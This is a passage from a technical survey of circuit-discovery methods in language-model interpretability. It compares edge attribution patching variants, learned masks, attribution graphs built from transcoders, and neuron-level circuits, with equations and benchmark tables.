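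$$\Delta L \approx (z'_u - z_u)^\top \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')\right).$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the token vectors of the original and counterfactual prompts, and $m$ is the number of steps, usually five. The sum uses the gradient at the end of each segment instead of its midpoint, so five steps give $-0.60$ in the tanh example, still a far better estimate than $-0.005$. EAP-IG can also use KL divergence, because the model's predictions on a blended prompt differ from those on the original, which makes the gradient nonzero.

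A real model is more complicated than the tanh example because blending the prompts changes every activation at once, while patching an edge changes only what that edge carries. So even with thousands of steps, EAP-IG might not give the exact effect of patching one edge.

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP with EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small. On subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet", EAP's circuits reproduced none of the behaviour until they had 1,000 edges. EAP had missed the edge from the input to the first MLP layer, and many of the heads it selected had no inputs from the rest of the circuit. Removing these disconnected parts left nothing of the circuits with 100 or 200 edges. EAP-IG avoided this problem. On the task of naming a given capital's country, its faithfulness was at least 0.2 higher than EAP's at every circuit size.

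On IOI with the logit difference, the two gradient methods, EAP and EAP-IG, levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits based on exact patching of each edge soon exceeded 0.8. EAP-IG's scores correlated better with the exact effects than EAP's did, but EAP ranked the full list of edges more accurately. EAP-IG did better among the top 50 or so edges, which matter most in a small circuit.

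EAP-IG takes about five times as many gradient calculations as EAP, which is still relatively little computation. Mueller and colleagues also tested a version that blends the activations at each layer in turn instead of the prompts. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, this takes about 60 steps instead of five. Another variant, EAP-GP, replaces the straight path between the prompts with one that follows the model's own gradients. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) reports that EAP-GP takes about twice as much computation as EAP-IG. The toolkit includes 13 search algorithms, with EAP-IG as the recommended default. This is a reasonable choice for anyone who has counterfactual prompts and a model with billions of parameters.

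### Replacing the gradient

Relevance patching (*RelP*; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) avoids the extra steps. It multiplies the same difference in activations by a different coefficient, which comes from an older technique for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. For example, GPT-2's MLP layers use a function that multiplies $x$ by a factor $\Phi(x)$ between 0 and 1. An ordinary gradient accounts for how $\Phi(x)$ varies with $x$, but RelP holds $\Phi(x)$ fixed at its current value. It also holds fixed the attention weights and the rescaling factor applied before each read.

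In the tanh example, this means treating $\tanh(x)/x$ as a constant. At $x = 4$ the ratio is 0.2498, and multiplying it by $-4$ gives the right answer in a single step. But this works only because the counterfactual value is zero. The table compares the estimates when $x$ moves from 4 to 0 and from 4 to 2.

| Estimate | From 4 to 0 | From 4 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True change | −0.999 | −0.035 |
| Gradient at 4, as in EAP | −0.005 | −0.003 |
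| Gradient at 4 plus the second-order term | −0.027 | −0.008 |
| Five gradients at the points EAP-IG uses | −0.600 | −0.023 |
| Five gradients at midpoints | −0.999 | −0.034 |
| Fixed factor, as in RelP | −0.999 | −0.500 |

For the smaller change, RelP's approach gives an estimate about 14 times too large. The second-order term, which accounts for how fast the gradient is changing, helps only slightly because the curve is nearly flat at 4. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction for attribution patching. Such a correction should help most when the curve bends noticeably near the original value.

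RelP performed much better on real models than this toy example might suggest. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues patched the components of eight models on 100 pairs of IOI prompts and compared the measured effects with the estimates from attribution patching and RelP. For the MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, attribution patching's estimates had almost no correlation with the measured effects (0.006), while RelP's had a correlation of 0.956. RelP's gains were also large for the residual stream, but smaller for attention outputs.

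The attention rule may be one reason. If the attention weights are fixed, RelP can't attribute any effect to a component that comes from changing a head's query or key. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit work mainly by changing the name movers' queries, so a search with this rule would miss most of their effect. Researchers can choose other rules, but must do so for each kind of model. RelP takes about as much compute as ordinary attribution patching, so it is most attractive when MLP layers matter and the architecture already has suitable rules.

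### Learning which edges to keep

A third approach gives every edge an adjustable switch, called a mask, and trains all the masks together. The model's own weights stay fixed. If $z_{ji}$ is the mask on the edge from component $j$ to component $i$, then component $i$ reads

$$\sum_j \big[\, z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j \,\big],$$

where $y_j$ is the current output of component $j$ and $\tilde{y}_j$ is its output on the counterfactual prompt. A mask of 1 keeps the edge, 0 ablates it, and 0.5 mixes the two values equally. Training minimises

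$$D_{\text{KL}}(\text{model} \,\|\, \text{circuit}) + \lambda \times (\text{number of edges kept}).$$

The first term rewards matching the model and the second rewards a small circuit. In Edge Pruning, Bhaskar and colleagues' method, the user sets a target size instead, and the method adjusts $\lambda$ during training to approach it.

In the example with edges A and B, removing both adds 0.62 to the divergence and removing one adds only 0.02. Training can account for this because the divergence is computed with all the current masks applied together. But it might also give each edge a mask of 0.5, so that each carries part of the signal. Rounding the masks to 0 or 1 after training could then change the circuit's behaviour considerably. Edge Pruning reduces this risk by drawing the masks at random during training from a distribution in which values of exactly 0 and 1 are common. It also learns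 a mask for each component, which can remove all of that component's outgoing edges. Without these component masks, Bhaskar and colleagues had trouble reaching small circuits.

They compared the three methods on IOI at the same circuit size, about 3.4% of GPT-2 small's edges. All runs used one Nvidia H100 graphics processor.

| Method | KL divergence, 200 prompts | Time, 200 prompts | KL divergence, 100,000 prompts | Time, 100,000 prompts |
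|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | – | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

More prompts did not help EAP, which suggests its errors come from the approximation rather than a shortage of data. Edge Pruning took about the same time for both datasets because it ran for 3,000 training steps on each. Its advantage was much smaller on simpler tasks, such as IOI with a single sentence template. It also recovered both compiled circuits that Conmy and colleagues had used, though the list-reversing circuit needed more than eight times as many steps as the other and some trial and error with the settings.

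The largest model Bhaskar and colleagues searched was CodeLlama-13B, with 3.87 million edges. They asked it to evaluate expressions such as "((not not True) and False) or True", prompting it with either an instruction or three worked examples. Edge Pruning found one circuit for each kind of prompt.

| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy with an instruction | Accuracy after examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
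| Found with the instruction | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Found with examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

Each circuit used less than 0.04% of the edges and came within three percentage points of the model's accuracy on its own kind of prompt. However, the instruction circuit gave the same answer as the model on only 90% of the prompts, so it made some mistakes that the model did not. The edges shared by both circuits did much better than guessing, which is decent evidence that the model partly uses the same mechanism in both settings.

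Each of these searches took 32 H100 processors about 35 hours. The searches also need a lot of memory because every component reads a different mixture of earlier outputs, so the program has to store those outputs separately instead of adding them into one residual stream. Understanding the resulting circuits was even harder. Bhaskar and colleagues found two connected heads that seem to help evaluate "a or b", but left most of both circuits unexplained.

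Training a mask can also produce a circuit that works without reflecting anything the model has learned. Conmy and colleagues tested an older mask method on a network whose trained weights they had reset. With zero ablation, the method could still reduce the divergence considerably, which suggests that it was partly constructing a circuit. Bhaskar and colleagues guarded against overfitting by scoring circuits on new prompts, but new prompts of the same kind would not reveal every circuit constructed this way. They also found that circuits trained from different random starting points shared only some of their edges. Learned masks are worth using when the behaviour varies a lot between prompts, a gradient method gives poor circuits and there is enough memory.

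### Sampling combinations of edges

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) introduces another way to learn masks, called Uniform Gradient Sampling (UGS). UGS gives each edge a probability of belonging to the circuit. During training, it samples many combinations of edges, keeping some, removing others and setting the rest to a random mixture of their original and replacement values.

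The random mixtures provide an efficient estimate of what an edge contributes. If $\alpha$ is the proportion of the original value that an edge carries, then

$$\int_0^1 \frac{dL}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha = L(1) - L(0).$$

The average gradient over all values of $\alpha$ equals the full effect of restoring the edge. Integrated gradients rely on the same fact, but UGS measures the effect while other edges are randomly present or absent. Switching the edge on and off would give the same average, though the result would vary a lot from sample to sample, mainly because the other edges keep changing.

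Suppose edges A and B are each present half the time. Removing A adds 0.02 when B is present and 0.60 when B is absent, so the average effect of A is 0.31, and B gets the same score. A method that tests each edge in the intact model would score both at 0.02 and discard them. UGS can detect at the start that both matter, although the penalty on circuit size may still lead it to drop one.

Li and Janson also proposed replacing the ablated activations with learned values, chosen to harm the model's performance least. When Mueller and colleagues combined this with EAP, they did not find that it improved circuits. They ran UGS itself only on GPT-2 small and the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5, because it needed too much memory for larger models.

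### Searching without counterfactual prompts

Some methods need only the original prompts, which helps when nobody can write a sensible counterfactual. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) starts at the output and traces the largest contributions to the residual stream backwards. It keeps an edge when the vector one component writes closely resembles the vector the next one reads.

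This is quick, but it never intervenes on the model. A component can write a large vector that later components ignore, or a small one that has a large effect. *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of how models process different languages, reports that information flow routes tend to produce larger circuits with more generic components. Without a counterfactual, the method can't separate the components that produce "Mary" rather than "John" from those that keep the sentence grammatical, so the study also used path patching. Information flow routes are best for exploring an unfamiliar behaviour before designing a more precise test.

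Contextual decomposition instead follows one component's contribution forwards. It splits each activation $x$ into a part $r$ that comes from the chosen component and a remainder $x - r$. Linear steps keep the two parts separate, but nonlinear steps mix them, so the method needs a rule for dividing the result. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) reports that the method's circuits could match the full model's performance with fewer nodes than those from earlier methods on IOI, greater-than and docstring prompts. The method needs neither training nor gradients. Seth and colleagues had to use approximations to apply it to the position encodings and MLP layers of newer models, so its results on those models deserve extra checks.

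IBCircuit learns masks from the original prompts alone. It balances task performance against a penalty on the information that passes through the masks. By default it trains for 1,000 passes over the data, so it still takes considerable compute even without counterfactual prompts.

### Reusing one search on new behaviours

All the methods so far must be rerun from scratch for each behaviour. Khadka's MechRL trains one policy, a small network that selects which edges to cut, and reuses it across behaviours. First, EAP-IG reduces the graph to the 3,000 highest-scoring edges. At each step, the policy then cuts 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cuts every edge that leaves one component, or stops. After each cut, a single run of GPT-2 small measures the faithfulness $f$ of the remaining graph.

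Khadka trained the policy by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from numerical rewards. Each action earns the change it makes in

$$w\left(1 - \frac{k}{K}\right) - \lambda \max(0,\, f_{\text{target}} - f),$$

where $k$ of the original $K$ edges remain, and $w$ and $\lambda$ are constants. Removing edges increases the first term. The second term imposes a large penalty if faithfulness falls below the target.

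The 12 training behaviours were four variants each of IOI, greater-than and docstring completion. Khadka then froze the policy and applied it to seven others, including acronyms, multiple-choice questions and simple syllogisms. The policy found circuits with 480 to 1,175 edges and faithfulness between 0.83 and 1.00. Brief extra training on each new behaviour reduced the largest circuit from 1,175 edges to 290. Policies trained from scratch for more than twice as long usually kept many more edges, which is good evidence that the original policy had learned something general about pruning.

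Between 30% and 50% of the edges the policy kept would not have been in a circuit of the same size built from EAP-IG's highest-scoring edges, and removing them lowered faithfulness for nine of ten behaviours. Khadka also compared the smallest circuit each method found with a faithfulness of at least 0.9. The EAP-IG figures come from the better of two searches, one that scored edges by logit difference and one that used KL divergence. The MechRL figures for acronyms, syllogisms and capitals include the extra training.

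| Behaviour | ACDC, edges | EAP-IG, edges | MechRL, edges | ACDC, model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 84 | 100 | 464 | 4,383 |
| Acronyms | 103 | 100 | 445 | 3,401 |
| IOI | 211 | 1,000 | 1,123 | 11,918 |
| Docstring | 502 | 2,000 | 725 (0.89) | 19,940 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | Not reached with 3,000 | 290 | 7,682 |
| Capital of a country | Not reached; best 0.72 | 3,000 | 650 (0.89) | 5,171 |

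EAP-IG did well when a few edges produced most of the behaviour, as in the greater-than task, but needed very large circuits when the behaviour was spread over many edges. MechRL was more consistent, though ACDC usually found much smaller circuits.

MechRL takes about 2,500 model runs for each new behaviour, while ACDC averages roughly 8,300 across Khadka's ten behaviours. But training the policy took about 600,000 runs, so MechRL's total would fall below ACDC's only after roughly 100 new behaviours. With the extra training, which takes about 40,000 runs per behaviour, its total would always be higher. For now MechRL is an interesting demonstration, but someone who needs a circuit for one behaviour has little reason to choose it.

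### Combining and choosing methods

Combining methods is often the least compute-intensive way to improve a search. Syed and colleagues ran EAP before ACDC, Bhaskar and colleagues suggest running it before Edge Pruning, and MechRL depends on EAP-IG. The first method has to keep enough edges, because the second can't recover edges the first discarded. Khadka had to leave out induction, the continuation of a repeated sequence, because a faithful circuit appeared only when the starting set contained about 16,000 edges, half the graph.

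EAP-IG is a sensible default for a large model. If the circuit it finds is too large or reproduces the behaviour poorly, a slower method can then be run on the remaining edges. For a model the size of GPT-2 small, ACDC or Edge Pruning is practical from the start.

| Method | Cost | Memory | Joint effects of edges | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | One model run per edge tested | Low | Tests each edge after the earlier deletions | Keeps one of several redundant edges, depending on the order |
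| EAP | Two forward passes and one backward pass | Moderate | Ignored | Misses edges where the gradient is nearly zero |
| EAP-IG | About five times EAP | Moderate | Ignored when scoring edges | Needs very large circuits for widely spread behaviours |
| RelP | About the same as EAP | Moderate | Ignored | Misjudges effects when its rules do not suit the component |
| Edge Pruning | Thousands of training steps | High | Trains all edges together | Can build a circuit the model does not normally use |
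| UGS | A full training run | Very high | Samples many combinations | Runs out of memory on larger models |
| Information flow routes | One forward pass per prompt | Low | Ignored | Includes large contributions that have no effect |
| Contextual decomposition | Forward calculations for each source component | Moderate | Follows contributions through later components | Divides contributions wrongly at nonlinear steps |
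| MechRL | About 2,500 runs per behaviour, after 600,000 for training | Low | Measures the result of each group of cuts | Can't recover edges that EAP-IG discarded |

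## Circuits built from features and neurons

Most of the searches described so far return attention heads and whole MLP layers. An edge into an MLP layer of GPT-2 small shows that some of the layer's 3,072 neurons matter, but not which ones or what they represent. If the nodes were features, each could have a label, and a person could follow concepts from the prompt to the answer. Finding such a circuit combines the two kinds of search, with a feature search supplying the candidate nodes and a circuit search selecting and connecting the ones that matter.

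### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits of this kind in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream of every layer. Each SAE rewrites an activation vector $x$ as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \varepsilon(x),$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$, $v_i$ is its direction and $b$ is a constant vector. The error term $\varepsilon(x)$ is whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, here between 1% and 15% of the variance. Because the equation includes the error, it is exact, and rewriting the activations this way doesn't change the model's output. Marks and colleagues made each error term a node too. Nobody can label it, but it shows how much of a behaviour depends on things the SAE has missed.

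The search works much like EAP-IG. For the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers", the metric is the difference between the log probabilities of "is" and "are". The program uses gradients at ten points between the two prompts to estimate how much each feature and error term affects the metric, and keeps those with a large enough effect as nodes. It scores the edges between nodes in a similar way and uses a second threshold to choose which edges to keep. If no counterfactual prompt exists, the program estimates the effect of setting each feature to zero.

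Marks and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of subject–verb agreement. In "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the next verb must agree with "athlete", not the nearer noun "managers". Feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 to account for half. The comparison somewhat favours the feature circuits because they include error nodes, each of which is a whole vector, while a neuron is a single number. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model, so the labelled features alone could not account for its performance. The researchers scored the circuits only from layer 2 onwards because features in the earliest layers respond to particular words, and the test sentences used different ones.

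Raising the threshold until 86 nodes remained made the circuit for the "athlete" sentences small enough to label by hand. In one pathway, features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. In another, features that detect the boundaries of the relative clause help carry the subject's number to the end of the clause. The explanation is plausible, but the circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so it leaves most of the behaviour unexplained.

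### Repairing a classifier

An incomplete circuit can still be useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell biographies of professors from those of nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. On a balanced test set, it mostly detected gender.

The researchers then found a circuit of 67 features for the classifier's decisions and read passages that activated each feature. They judged 55 features irrelevant to profession, including some that promote words associated with women, and set all 55 to zero. They call this procedure SHIFT. "Worst group" in the table is the lowest accuracy among male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Because the test set is balanced, a classifier that ignores gender should predict gender correctly about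 50% of the time.

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removing them and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The repaired classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data, although the researchers repaired it without using any. They abandoned the same procedure with neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used the balanced labels to choose 55 neurons to remove, accuracy on profession reached only 75.5%. This is good evidence that features can be used to repair a classifier in practice. But gender is easy to recognise in a list of passages, and a subtler shortcut might be harder to spot.

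### Thousands of circuits without a chosen behaviour

People usually choose the behaviour before a circuit search starts. Marks and colleagues automated this step as well, by grouping passages on which Pythia-70M had similar activations or gradients. For each group, their program searched for a circuit that predicts the next token, producing thousands of circuits in total.

In one group, the model had to predict the next number in a sequence, such as "4" after "A3 … A". The circuit for this group combined a general feature for successors with narrower features that recognise the repeated "A". Another group, in which the next word was "to", also contained two mechanisms. Grouping by activations and gradients therefore did not guarantee one mechanism per group. Rai, Geva and Yao later studied the same problem in hand-written datasets.

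The software did not label the features in these circuits, and Marks and colleagues called evaluating the groups and circuits an important open problem. Training the SAEs required the most computation. For a larger model, Gemma-2 2B, Marks and colleagues used existing public SAEs.

### Replacing the MLP layers

SAEs describe activations at particular places in the model, but an MLP layer between two SAE features is still nonlinear, so the effect of the first feature on the second depends on everything else that enters the layer. Transcoders avoid this problem by replacing the layer itself with sparse features.

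Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a variant called a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the reconstructed MLP output $\hat{y}^\ell$ are

$$a^\ell = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'},$$

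where $\sigma$ sets values below a threshold to zero. As with an SAE, training penalises poor reconstruction and the use of many features at once.

Circuits are shorter when features can write to several layers, as in a cross-layer transcoder. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features in layer 1. The shorter path is easier to read but may omit something the model does. In the longer version, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two concepts then reinforced each other over several layers, which the cross-layer graph does not show.

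### Building an attribution graph

With a trained transcoder, Ameisen and colleagues trace one prompt at a time:

1. Run the original model and record its attention weights and the factors by which it rescales the residual stream. Keep both fixed from here on.
2. Replace the MLP layers with the transcoder's features. Add an error node wherever the reconstruction differs from the real MLP output, so that the final output matches exactly.
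3. Calculate how much each active feature, token and error node contributes directly to each later feature and to the answer.
4. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the answer.
5. Label the remaining features and group those with similar roles.
6. Inhibit or activate these groups in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

The first two steps make the third simple. With the attention weights and rescaling factors fixed, signals between features travel only along linear routes. The contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

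$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the combined weight of all direct routes from $s$ to $t$. The input to $t$ is the sum of all such contributions, and $t$ becomes active if the sum passes its threshold. No counterfactual prompt is needed. EAP's gradients only approximate the effect of an edge, but these contributions add up exactly. However, they are exact for a frozen copy of the model with substitute parts, so they may not describe the original model.

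Even a short prompt can have millions of edges. To decide which to keep, the program puts the absolute edge strengths in a matrix $A$, scaled so that the inputs to each node sum to 1, and calculates

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

$A$ contains the direct connections, $A^2$ the paths with two steps, $A^3$ those with three, and so on. $B$ therefore gives each node's total influence on the answer over paths of every length. For one prompt about an acronym, the default setting kept 55 nodes, which accounted for 70% of the input to the important nodes. A graph of 236 nodes accounted for 87%.

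People label and group the features. For example, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so the researchers treated the three as one group. They tried clustering features automatically, but none of the methods produced all the groups they needed. A label or group that suits one prompt may not suit another.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

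*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, using 30 million features. In one example, the model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised the association between Dallas and Austin, or worked out the state first.

In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated features that promote naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features then activated features that promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model takes the intermediate step through Texas, although it also uses a shortcut.

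They tested this by inhibiting each group in the original model. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the features for naming a capital made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

In a second, more demanding test, the researchers traced the same question about Oakland and found the corresponding California features. When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Many kinds of damage could stop a model from saying "Austin", but few would make it name the capital of the inserted state. Some swaps worked only with much stronger activation, mostly when the inserted place was not a US state.

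The design of these tests partly favors agreement with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues choose how strongly to intervene and up to which layer. Effects on features before that layer agree with the graph automatically, because the procedure holds those layers fixed. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer. They also chose the labels and groups before running the interventions, which makes it harder to fit the explanation to the results.

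### Adding 36 and 59

Attribution graphs can also reveal an algorithm that nobody specified in advance. Mueller and colleagues searched for a carry variable in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 with little success. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59, they found several parallel routes. One used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Others estimated the sum's size, and combining these results gave 95.

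It is reasonable to guess that Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 add by combining approximate rules, since earlier studies had found such combinations in language models. If they do, a search for one variable that records the carry could fail even with a perfect search method.

The interventions mostly supported the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues inhibited the features for a final 6, the model answered 98, as though it had added 9 and 9. By the same reasoning, inhibiting the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. They warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

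### How much the graphs capture

Ameisen and colleagues measured how well the features replace the MLP layers without the error nodes. Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. Its reconstruction error was about 11.5%, and the model with substitute layers chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. To exclude trivial cases, they tested only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, 30 million features gave a reconstruction error of 21.7%, with 235 active per token.

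In a graph for one example prompt, 61% of the influence on the answer traced back to the prompt's tokens. The rest came from error nodes, which the graph does not explain. With ordinary transcoders of the same total size, only 37% traced back to the tokens.

A copy can match a model's activations without using the same mechanism, so the researchers compared one feature's influence on another in the graphs with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72. In a broader test, they perturbed the original model and the frozen copy in the same way. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so a single link in a graph is more trustworthy than a long chain of links.

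Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They selected their published examples from these successes and say even those explain only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. One failure involved a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace why the model refused.

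Graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people suppress "can't answer" features. Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing that the "can't answer" features are off. The researchers found these inactive features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. A counterfactual prompt was useful again, although the method doesn't require one.

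Training a cross-layer transcoder takes a lot of computing power, but others can reuse a trained one. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a library that uses a trained transcoder to build attribution graphs for open models. It displays the graphs in a browser and lets users test them by changing features. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

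### What frozen attention leaves out

Because the attention weights are fixed, a graph can show what information a head moved but not why it attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The model continues with "Sally" because that word followed "Aunt" earlier, but the graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" promoted the answer.

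The same problem arises with multiple-choice questions. When the model correctly answered that the Second World War ended in 1945, option B, the graph traced the answer to the letter B in the question but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. For IOI, a graph would trace the answer to "Mary" but not show how the S-inhibition heads reduced attention to "John".

In principle, features can explain attention too. Suppose the attending token's vector is $x_d = \sum_i a_i u_i$ and the attended token's vector is $x_s = \sum_j b_j v_j$, where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are feature activations and $u_i$ and $v_j$ are their directions. If $\Omega$ combines the head's query and key weights, the attention score is

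$$x_d^\top \Omega\, x_s = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\, u_i^\top \Omega\, v_j.$$

Each pair of features has its own term. In the first example, a large term might pair a feature for "the current word is Aunt" with one for "the previous word was Aunt". But with 100 active features on each side, there are 10,000 pairs for just one head and one pair of tokens. Several heads may also contribute to the same behavior, and then the terms for any one head would explain only part of it.

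ACC++, a later method by Franco and colleagues, splits attention scores along directions from each head's own weights, so it has far fewer pairs to consider and requires no trained dictionary. Unlike transcoders, it cannot trace computation through MLP layers. Studying a behaviour that depends on both attention and MLP layers would therefore require combining the two approaches.

### Neurons as nodes

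SAEs and transcoders are separate networks that must be trained, and they add errors of their own. Using the model's neurons as nodes would avoid both problems. Many researchers had dismissed this option because circuits built from neurons seemed to be much larger and individual neurons seemed to have several unrelated meanings.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that earlier comparisons had treated the wrong values as neurons. An MLP layer expands its input into thousands of hidden activations, applies a nonlinear function, and compresses the result into an output vector. Marks and colleagues had used the coordinates of output vectors as neurons. Those coordinates have no special status, because one could rotate the output and adjust the weights applied to it without changing the model's behaviour. The hidden activations cannot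 be freely rotated this way, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. A concept is therefore more likely to line up with a single hidden activation than with a single output coordinate.

On the agreement tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, switching from outputs to hidden activations made circuits about 100 times smaller. The circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits until Arora and colleagues replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which holds some nonlinear factors fixed. About 200 neurons then reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, and ablating them almost eliminated it. The model has roughly 459,000 MLP neurons, though the count of 200 treats the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes.

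The researchers also traced "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" in a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained for conversation. The program returned 257 neurons, and they selected 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups as the features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. For instance, inhibiting the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. One neuron in layer 23 could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

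Finding such similar steps in a different model with different units is impressive. But the researchers already knew which groups to look for, and they removed 12 neurons from the circuits by hand. Their method also freezes attention, so it too leaves unexplained why the model attends where it does. They concede that a fairly comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

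Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons on all their measures, including interpretability. Their neuron baseline kept only activations above a fixed threshold, and Arora and colleagues object that a fair comparison would have applied the same gradient-based tracing to neurons as to features. Arora and colleagues' own comparison covers circuit size and how well the circuits reproduce the behaviour, and its results depend on the quality of the public SAEs they used. So neurons now look like a strong baseline for finding a circuit, but it is less clear which units make the circuit easiest to understand.

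### The dispute over superposition

The success of neuron circuits reopened the question of whether most neurons can be interpreted. If models use superposition to store many more concepts than they have neurons, a typical neuron should be hard to interpret. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are not hard to interpret. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis.

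*Zoom In*, which Cammarata helped write, presented some of the original evidence for neurons with unrelated meanings. Cammarata now thinks that the neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars detects a V shape found in both. *Zoom In* also described a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, as if stored there for later use. Cammarata found that no later neuron uses that combination.

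Cammarata also retrained the image model behind these examples with a more modern architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. This raised the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret from almost none to 99–100%. Neurons that still appear to have several meanings may have grown from one meaning into related ones. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

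For language models, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately because each can have its own role. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves had one main role, about 7% had two related roles, and 2–4% remained unexplained. These figures depend on how many weak activations the audit includes and on what counts as one role. This is a serious weakness, because a loose enough definition could make almost any neuron appear to have a single role.

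A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea more systematically on a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model that sends each token through a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Turning off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a description of what each neuron does. Using these descriptions, a second language model was 95% accurate at telling passages that activate a neuron from random text. Random text is an easy comparison because a neuron for Colorado, for example, would rarely fire on it.

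A harder test removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The descriptions therefore capture much of what strong activations do, but weaker activations are harder to describe.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and promotes "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Changing a fact usually meant changing many neurons, though most of them represented concepts related to the fact.

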